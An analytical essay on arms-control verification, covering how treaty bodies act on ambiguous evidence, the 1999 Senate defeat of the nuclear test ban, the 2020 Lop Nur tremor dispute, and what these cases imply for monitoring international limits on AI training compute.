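Treaties have dealt with doubtful evidence in very different ways.

| | Standing Consultative Commission | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a case | Either government | Any member state | Usually the agency's director general, on the inspectors' evidence |
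| Access to the site | None | Within about five days of notice | Depends on the state's safeguards agreement |
| Who decides | The two governments, by agreement | A council of 41 members | A majority of those voting on a 35-member board |
| Main weakness | Either side can prolong the talks | States are reluctant to ask | Votes can come years after the first evidence |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first missile treaties. Its meetings were private, so a government could correct a mistake without publicly admitting it. Private discussion works well for misunderstandings but badly against a government determined to mislead, because the commission could not inspect sites or overrule anyone.

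Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. A suspected state needs 31 council members to vote its way to block the inspection, but might need only a few if inspections required approval. The state may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site while the two sides negotiate over access.

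On paper this is the strongest of the three procedures, yet no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser takes a risk by requesting an inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless, and a guilty state that cleaned up in time can claim the inspectors cleared it.

The IAEA board spreads responsibility for an accusation among many governments. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

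### How many votes a response should need

A board's voting rule affects both how often it misses real violations and how often it acts on false alarms. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of four states that must vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. Each state is more likely to vote for retaliation when the attack is real than when it is a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to a board judging a treaty violation.

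In one of Aambø's examples, each member votes to respond in 75 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms. The binomial formula gives these results.

| Votes needed | Chance of responding to a real attack | Chance of responding to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 32% | 0.01% |
| One member decides alone | 75% | 10% |

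Requiring two of the four members to vote for a response reduces both missed attacks and responses to false alarms, compared with letting one member decide. Across 13 combinations of voting probabilities, members using this rule responded on average to 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms. Aambø calls this majority rule, although it requires only half the votes.

Two votes score best because Aambø's measure subtracts the false-alarm percentage from the percentage of real attacks answered, which treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally important. However, most suspicions that reach a board may be mistaken. If only one case in ten were real, requiring three votes would produce fewer errors overall in the example above. A high threshold also weakens deterrence. Suppose monitors detect half of all violations and the board answers 95 per cent of those. A violator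 then faces a 47 per cent chance of punishment. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance is 16 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed to deter the state in the earlier break-even example.

The model assumes that members judge independently and vote honestly. If all four members base their votes on the same report, their vote is no more reliable than that report. In 2003 several governments relied on the same defector's story about Iraq, which was wrong. Allies may also vote to protect each other regardless of the evidence. A board for AI would need members with their own sources of information, or at least their own analysts with access to the raw data.

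### Missing chips and refused inspections

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings about AI, in rising order of severity:

1. Ask for clarification.
2. Investigate the particular organisation, site or employees under suspicion, for instance by sampling their work more often.
3. Use more intrusive checks, which might eventually let foreign inspectors read the developer's code.
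4. Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continues.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

The case for such a ladder is that acting on weak evidence does much less harm at the bottom than at the top. Let p be the probability that the state is cheating, M the benefit of acting if it is, and W the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

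p > W / (W + M)

A 5 per cent suspicion is enough to justify an inspection if a justified inspection does 19 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. For an attack, the threshold rises to 95 per cent if a wrongful attack does 19 times as much harm as a justified one does good. Tucker similarly thinks a preponderance of evidence, the standard in civil lawsuits, may be enough to express concern or justify a challenge inspection, while sanctions need something closer to the proof required in a criminal trial. He also records the reply of Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, that governments applying rigid standards of proof will never penalize violators.

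Suppose a state's records leave 1,000 H100s unexplained. The chips may have failed, or a clerk may have miscounted them, and the Iraqi case shows the danger of treating a gap in the records as a hidden stockpile. Monitors could first check serial numbers and repair records, then inspect the chips' last known location and interview the staff there. How fast they must work depends on the agreement. The chips could reach the main limit in the MIRI draft in 12 days, so a month of correspondence would be too slow. They would need decades to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so under that limit the gap could wait for a routine audit.

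A refused inspection differs from other ambiguous evidence because the state has chosen to refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it indicates a substantive one. Without such a rule, a refusal is weak evidence of cheating, since honest states have secrets too. Suppose one state in 100 is cheating, and that 60 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of honest states would refuse. A state that refuses then has about a 6 per cent chance of being a cheater. If a penalty for refusing cut the honest states' refusal rate to 1 per cent and left the cheaters' rate unchanged, that chance would rise to 38 per cent. The rule is fair only if honest states have an acceptable way to comply, such as covering unrelated equipment or letting a neutral team inspect. If a state rejects every such offer, there are much stronger grounds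 for a pause or a partial penalty.

Baker and colleagues include partial penalties to deter a state from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. If each incident brought 30 per cent of the full penalty, a state whose project caused five incidents would face one and a half times the full penalty. But an honest state would also face 30 per cent of the full penalty for a single false alarm, so partial penalties make more sense after a pattern of incidents than after one unexplained reading.

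### The time a careful response takes

The main objection to a graduated response is that it gives a cheat time to finish. Suppose a state has two weeks to answer questions and a month of consultation follows. Inspectors then need five days to gain access and three weeks to analyse what they find, and a board takes another two weeks to vote. The process lasts 12 weeks, during which a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another.

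In Gan's model, with a response window of 12 months, a 12-week procedure raises the rate of monitoring needed to deter cheating by about 30 per cent. If the procedure took more than about five months, the two countries would not find an agreement worth its monitoring costs, even at the start.

Negotiators can save time by setting deadlines in advance and running some steps in parallel. Inspectors can travel while diplomats ask questions, and an inspection can go ahead by default, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pausing a declared data centre early also stops the suspected work during the investigation. Baker and colleagues would reserve pauses for extreme cases because they could be very expensive, but pausing one suspicious cluster for a week would cost far less than closing all of a country's data centres for three months.

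A pause does nothing about chips that monitors cannot find. The complying state can protect itself against a hidden cluster only by preparing to restart its own programme while the investigation continues. It could assemble staff and free up computing power without beginning a forbidden training run, and stand down if the suspicion proved false. But its rival might see these preparations as the start of a breakout, so the agreement would have to specify which ones a state may make while an alarm is unresolved.

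## Verification objections in the 1999 Senate vote on the nuclear test ban

Doubts about verification can also stop an agreement before it begins. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach a complete ban on nuclear tests because they could not agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it included a worldwide monitoring network. Many opponents said nobody could verify compliance.

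### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 it was again talking of two or three, while the United States had lowered its demand from 20 to seven.

American officials wanted inspections because they believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, The Harvard Crimson explained that March. Critics thought better seismographs had already made inspections unnecessary. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that the American negotiators had called two or three inspections unacceptable in January. They were also reluctant to agree on a number before they knew how the inspections would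 work. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told the president that the talks had reached a complete impasse. Officials had considered falling back to five or six inspections, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would accept those either.

Three and seven inspections were both small numbers compared with the number of tremors. Suppose instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Seven inspections would catch at least one of the five tests about 42 per cent of the time, and three inspections about 20 per cent. If Sykes and Evernden were right that a violator would want the odds of detection below 30 per cent, seven inspections might have deterred a violator when three might not. In practice,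 inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, which would have improved the odds of detection with either number.

Khrushchev ended the argument over inspections in July 1963. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which would avoid the problem of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. On 15 July he told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would allow no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments signed the limited ban in August, and both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

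### What the monitoring network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Nearly 180 countries have ratified it, but it cannot enter into force without the ratification of 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

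The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, runs the network anyway. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

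Negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton that nobody had tried to hide. It can now detect smaller ones. In an earlier statement, the CTBTO (2026) put the threshold at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a secret test can request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must vote for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a lower barrier for challenge inspections.

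### The case against the treaty

President Clinton sent the nuclear test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and the Senate debated it in October 1999. On 8 October, Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, called it "totally unverifiable", according to the Congressional Record (1999). He judged it by the Reagan-era standard of effective verification.

Kyl said the United States could not confidently detect and identify tests of one kiloton or less. American tests of one to ten kilotons had generally been large enough to prove a new weapon design, and he thought other countries might be able to assess their weapons with even smaller tests.

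A state could also muffle a larger test in an underground cavity. Kyl said this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70, so that a 1,000-ton test would look like an ordinary test of 14 tons. He described hiding a test as "a very simple task" for Russia or China, but later in the same speech acknowledged that the methods were expensive and complex. He seems to have believed that a state able to build nuclear weapons could afford these methods.

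Even good evidence might not have settled a dispute, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States understands the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. John Holum, a senior State Department official, told senators in June 1999 that the United States decided at the start of the negotiations not to seek an agreed definition. He said that specifying in technical terms what the treaty prohibited would have been extremely difficult and possibly counterproductive. Kyl feared that another government would take a looser view and carry out hydronuclear tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. Such a test would almost certainly escape detection, and a government caught doing one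 could argue that it was legal.

Kyl also drew on the doubts of intelligence officials. The Washington Post had reported that week that American agencies could not confidently detect low-yield tests. James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, had testified that a zero-yield ban was extraordinarily difficult to verify from afar, "to the point of near impossibility". Kyl cited other press reports that the agencies suspected China of carrying out a small test in June and Russia of carrying out another in the preceding few weeks. The CIA had been wrong about the tremor near Novaya Zemlya two years earlier, which was a reason to distrust the new suspicions but also a sign of how hard small events are to identify.

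### Whether small tests mattered

Supporters admitted that some tests would escape detection. Herb Kohl, a Democrat from Wisconsin, argued in the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October that "tests difficult to verify are at low enough levels to render them militarily insignificant". Barbara Boxer, a Democrat from California, quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen, who was confident that the United States would detect any testing extensive enough to undermine its nuclear deterrent. Harold Brown had defended SALT II in much the same way. Kohl also argued that the United States would have to look for foreign tests with or without the treaty, and that the treaty would give it several hundred more monitoring sites.

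Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger replied in a letter to the Senate, "I do not know how they can be so sure of this." He thought technology was changing too quickly for anyone to rule out gains from small tests, especially under a treaty with no end date.

The opponents' better answer was the old argument that even tests too small to produce a new weapon would let a rival keep checking its existing ones, while the American stockpile went untested. James Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, quoted Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, as saying that the United States would be "at an intolerable disadvantage".

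Kyl went further and counted any test as militarily significant if it gave a country information that helped it maintain or improve its weapons. Almost any test, however small, would meet that definition, so no monitoring system could have satisfied him. The State Department later went to the opposite extreme with its lenient standard for New START.

The stockpile argument also depends on how badly the United States needs to test. Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, found it odd that opponents feared a hostile state's crude, untested bomb but had so little confidence in 6,000 sophisticated American weapons. Even if 3,000 of them failed, he said, "We still have 3,000 left." He also pointed out that Robinson supported the treaty, so Robinson evidently did not think the real disadvantage he had warned about outweighed the benefits of a ban.

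### Other reasons for the defeat

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present", according to OnTheIssues, a website that records politicians' positions. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, so supporters were 19 votes short.

Many opponents cared at least as much about the reliability of American weapons as about foreign cheating. Six former defense secretaries wrote that declining confidence in the stockpile would be the "one dominant, inescapable result" of ratification. Kyl cited a 1993 presidential report that found about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after deployment. Better monitoring of Russia and China would not have addressed this objection.

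Supporters relied on a programme of computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments, on which the government planned to spend $45 billion over ten years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said they were confident it could maintain the stockpile. If the programme failed, the president could withdraw from the treaty and resume testing. Kissinger doubted that withdrawing would be easy, particularly with so many other countries in the treaty.

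The schedule left little time to change minds. Democrats had demanded action on the treaty for two years. At the end of September 1999, Republican leaders offered them a vote within two weeks, and they accepted. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, complained that the Foreign Relations Committee had scheduled one day of hearings, compared with 23 for the INF Treaty. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, replied that three committees had held a total of seven hearings and that the schedule allowed 22 hours of debate, more than twice what the START treaty had received. Helms had a fair point about the debate, but senators had much less expert testimony than they had for the INF Treaty.

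Once it was clear the treaty would lose, Clinton and more than 50 senators asked for a delay. *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (International Information Programs, 1999) reports that John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, also wanted to avoid a vote because of the message outright rejection would send abroad. The attempt at compromise failed on the day of the vote. Helms wanted a formal defeat because the United States had signed the treaty and would otherwise still have to respect its purpose. The motion to return to the treaty passed 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Daschle called the process "a partisan attempt to embarrass the President".

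Senators' views on seismology divided too neatly by party to have rested on the science alone, but partisanship does not explain everything. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had long supported arms control, regretted the timing of the vote and still opposed the treaty. His objections included weak monitoring, the lack of a definition of a nuclear test and the lack of effective penalties. Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington state who shared Lugar's views, said that better technology might one day make ratification advisable. Verification was probably a sincere and important objection for such senators. A better monitoring network is much less likely to have won over 19 of them, because it would not have resolved the concerns about the stockpile and penalties or reduced the hostility to Clinton.

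### What the National Academies found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the technical objections after the vote. In a 2002 report, they concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without nuclear tests if it kept funding the necessary work. They also judged that, once the monitoring network was fully working, no state could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even if it tried to muffle the blast.

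*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the findings on muffling from a second report, published in 2012. The factor of 70 that Kyl had used was the highest on record and came from a cavity in salt. In other rock the factor would be only 20 to 40, so a one-kiloton test would look like one of 25 to 50 tons instead of 14. A violator would also find it hard to predict how well the muffling would work.

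The 2012 report also considered what a state could learn from tests that escaped detection.

| Yield of the hidden test | What a state might gain |
|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining chain reaction | Safety checks, help with design calculations and confirmation of some simple designs |
| Up to 100 tons | Safety checks and development of simple, low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to one kiloton | Improved designs, confirmation of some untested designs and tests of compact weapons |

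These findings count against both sides of the 1999 debate. Kohl was too quick to dismiss tests that monitors might miss, because a muffled test of several hundred tons could be useful and might well go unrecognised. Kyl treated nearly every hidden test as a serious threat, although the smallest ones offer fairly little. The 2012 report found that Russia or China would need several tests above a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons well outside their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect those tests. The network's weakness is therefore greatest for tests between about 100 tons and one or two kilotons. This weakness matters more to an established nuclear power that wants to improve its weapons than to a new one, which could build a crude bomb without testing it.

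No president has asked the Senate to vote on the treaty again.

### Russia, China and the tremors of June 2020

Recent disputes have mostly concerned tests at the bottom of this range. In April 2025 the State Department repeated its 2020 charge against Russia but did not accuse China of such testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

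On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it to avoid detection. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty, which both countries have signed. China called the charge groundless and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

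Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day that the network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave more details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, which Yeaw traced to the Lop Nur test site about 450 miles away (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

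Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had recorded two very small tremors in the area, 12 seconds apart, but that both were far below the level at which it could identify a test. He said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are consistent, because recording a tremor is much easier than working out what caused it. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two tremors about 60 kilometres apart, although such weak signals are hard to locate precisely.

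NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found that the waves looked somewhat like those from an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

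Even if the tremor was a nuclear test, its importance would be unclear, because the seismic record alone cannot show whether the explosion was muffled. A signal like that of an ordinary five-ton explosion could have come from an unmuffled five-ton test, which would have been of limited use. It could also have come from a test of 100 to 200 tons in a rock cavity that weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, and a test of that size could help improve a weapon design.

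The accusation has nevertheless affected American policy. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to this just before accusing China. Yeaw defended the policy with Robinson's phrase from the 1999 debate, saying that "intolerable disadvantage" was exactly what was happening, according to The Washington Times (2026). The United States is also trying to improve its monitoring, and on 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to study how to detect muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

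On-site inspection is the treaty's method for investigating doubtful events, but the CTBTO cannot use it until the treaty enters into force. By refusing to ratify, the United States has helped to block the part of the verification system best suited to the small tests that worried its senators. For now, inspectors can only practise. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

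Governments could take smaller steps without the treaty. The Arms Control Association (2025) has proposed that the five main nuclear powers hold technical talks on how to resolve concerns about very small tests at their old test sites. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, and China raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The discussions have covered test sites as well as laboratories, according to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese news report. A visit to Lop Nur now might reveal little about a tremor in 2020, but if the two countries also let each other place seismographs near their test sites, the next tremor would be much easier to identify.

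## Why states differ in how much undetected cheating they accept

In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismologists. Such judgements vary with what a state would lose if deceived, how well it can monitor the other side on its own, how quickly it could respond, how much sensitive information inspectors would see, and who at home must approve the agreement.

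### What a state could lose, see and do alone

After the First World War, France had more to lose from secret German rearmament than Britain did. France insisted on inspections for any limit on armies or air forces, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Britain was more lenient towards Germany and opposed such inspections.

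The potential loss also depends on the limit. A state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons gains a great deal by hiding one, whereas one more adds little to a permitted arsenal of 100. A total ban therefore needs closer monitoring.

The great powers agreed to limit large warships in 1922 and 1930 without any inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one fairly soon, which left time to respond. The Admiralty thought any extra tonnage that navies might hide would be marginal. Aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and the powers never agreed on a limit for aircraft.

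A state's ability to monitor a rival on its own can change within a few years. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 the two countries had agreed on limits that satellites could check. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute it mainly to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s both used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the end of the decade the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. The two explanations are compatible, since better satellite photographs help only if analysts can tell the missiles from the space rockets.

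People in the same country can also disagree about its ability to respond to cheating. The State Department thought that Russian cheating under New START would hardly matter, because the United States could quickly load more warheads. DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, argued in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that cheating would be more dangerous because the United States lacked robust missile defences.

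### How monitoring can expose an honest state

Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms agreements are rare, because a state could remove the fear by admitting enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn. They model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The agreement has to meet two conditions:

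- The detection probability must be high enough to deter cheating.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

Suppose deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection, but the most access the inspected state can safely allow gives only a 40 per cent chance. Then no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one.

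If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could by arming without an agreement, and both sides would save money as long as they complied. This result assumes that monitoring costs almost nothing and never produces a false alarm. Gan's model shows how much the assumption about cost matters.

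In Iraq, for example, the Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had to examine the office to confirm that the programmes had ended, but the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security, including his palaces.

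Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that openness would ever end the sanctions. It might have resisted even if inspectors had posed no threat to Saddam.

Britain's reasons for refusing inspections in the early 1930s are better documented. The Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A suspicious rival could not have known that Britain was hiding weakness rather than a violation.

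The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The argument therefore matters if it is right, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

Open countries have less to hide from inspectors. If a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces, and civilian firms own the sites, inspectors learn few extra secrets. A government that conceals economic problems, corruption and disputes within the army has much more to lose from the same visit.

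### Soviet and American attitudes to inspection, 1946–1987

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its control in stages, as the authority's controls began to work. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and working out enforcement later. Krass, in the SIPRI book, thinks both positions were sincere. Americans thought a promise was worthless without controls, while Soviet officials saw monitoring without disarmament as a form of spying.

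The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin later said the American approach was like arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass replies on the Americans' behalf that it makes little sense to shoot the bear before finding out whether anyone can preserve the skin.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights could have reassured them. The photographs could also have given the US Air Force the accurate targets it lacked for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet Union, then the weaker side, refused, and many people believe that Washington had expected it to.

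In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a statement of principles for disarmament, but they immediately differed over what inspectors could count. The American negotiator, John McCloy, wanted them to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, accepted control over disarmament but not "control over armaments". Inspectors who watch a state destroy 100 missiles don't learn how many it has left, but letting them count the rest may reveal to an attacker where those missiles are.

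The Soviet Union resisted intrusive monitoring but sometimes proposed it. In one compilation of verification proposals, 6 of the 9 Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, compared with 20 of the 22 American ones. Some American officials were therefore wrong to claim that Moscow had never been willing to discuss inspections. But the proposals are weak evidence that either government was sincere, because both made proposals they expected the other to reject.

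Americans also had secrets to protect. In a 1951 report, the CIA recommended limiting inspections for this reason, although it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

The INF Treaty negotiations tested this reluctance. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related facilities. According to Coe and Vaynman, American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they sought narrower inspections, with access to one missile factory and a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations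 from this system.

Soviet leaders changed their minds too. Memoirs and Politburo accounts suggest they came to see the military's objections as an attempt to hide waste and incompetence, and thought inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. Much less is known about Soviet deliberations in earlier decades, so accounts of Moscow's motives then rely heavily on its public statements.

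### Technologies mixed into civilian industry

Inspectors checking a technology used throughout the economy may learn much more than they would at a missile factory, which has relatively few secrets unrelated to missiles. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armies and industry use them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
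|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970: no agreements limiting the weapons |

They call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" because monitors need close access, which reveals too much. Biotechnology is also in this group, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections.

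Satellites moved into the dead zone as they became more useful. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian but could not easily prove harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

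Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because of the same problem, and suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. Their historical account of satellites is persuasive, but their conclusion about AI goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that mainly improve other weapons, such as microprocessors. They describe AI in similar terms. They also assume that inspectors would need to see inside AI systems, whereas an agreement on training could start by counting chips. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. Such clusters are conspicuous, but the same one may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

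### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher (1990) argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think its verification will not cost too much. In Daley's summary of her work, "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Scientists can establish what instruments will miss, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept.

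People who must approve the same treaty may assume different things about how states behave. In *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange on arms control verification, Christopher Ford says that American conservatives tend to worry more about verification because they doubt that a treaty restrains a hostile state just by making something illegal.

Reassuring such people can make it harder to reach agreement with other countries. Gallagher (2011), in *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero*, gives the example of telling Americans that their superior conventional forces would keep them safe in a world with few nuclear weapons. Russian and Chinese planners who hear this have less reason to give up their own nuclear weapons.

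Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think domestic sceptics are hard to satisfy mainly because the other state cannot safely allow the inspections those sceptics demand. The best way to tell a real objection from a pretext is to see what a government does when the objection becomes easier to meet.

By this test, some strict verification standards were a way to refuse an agreement. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if Moscow proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union was very unlikely to agree. Van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a nuclear test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to delay a ban. The strongest evidence is the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even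 if it could be satisfactorily verified, which means that better seismographs would not have changed its position.

The INF Treaty suggests the opposite. American negotiators reduced their verification demands once they saw what equal inspections would expose at home, and then signed. The anti-satellite talks are a mixed case. Krass cites an analysis that found many Reagan officials opposed any anti-satellite agreement, whatever they said about verification. But the Carter administration had wanted a ban, and its officials also expected verification to be extremely difficult.

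A strict demand is therefore poor evidence of bad faith by itself. A government gives more reason for suspicion if it won't say what evidence would satisfy it, or if it raises the standard each time the other side comes close to meeting it.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set size. He expects the disputes over spying, doubt and domestic approval to feed one another:

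1. Each government fears espionage, so it limits what monitors may see.
2. With less information, monitors are less sure that the other side is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement point to this doubt and demand a higher standard.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the fear of espionage worse.

AI could make monitoring expose more secrets, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the same records. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from stored data. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

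Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring equipment to release only the information needed to judge compliance and letting the inspected state check what was released. The INF missile sensor worked this way, as would the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Daley admits that nobody has shown this can work for AI against a determined state. He also wants both sides to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed, so that any demand for more access has to be based on weaknesses measured in the tests.

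### The United States, China and states without frontier AI

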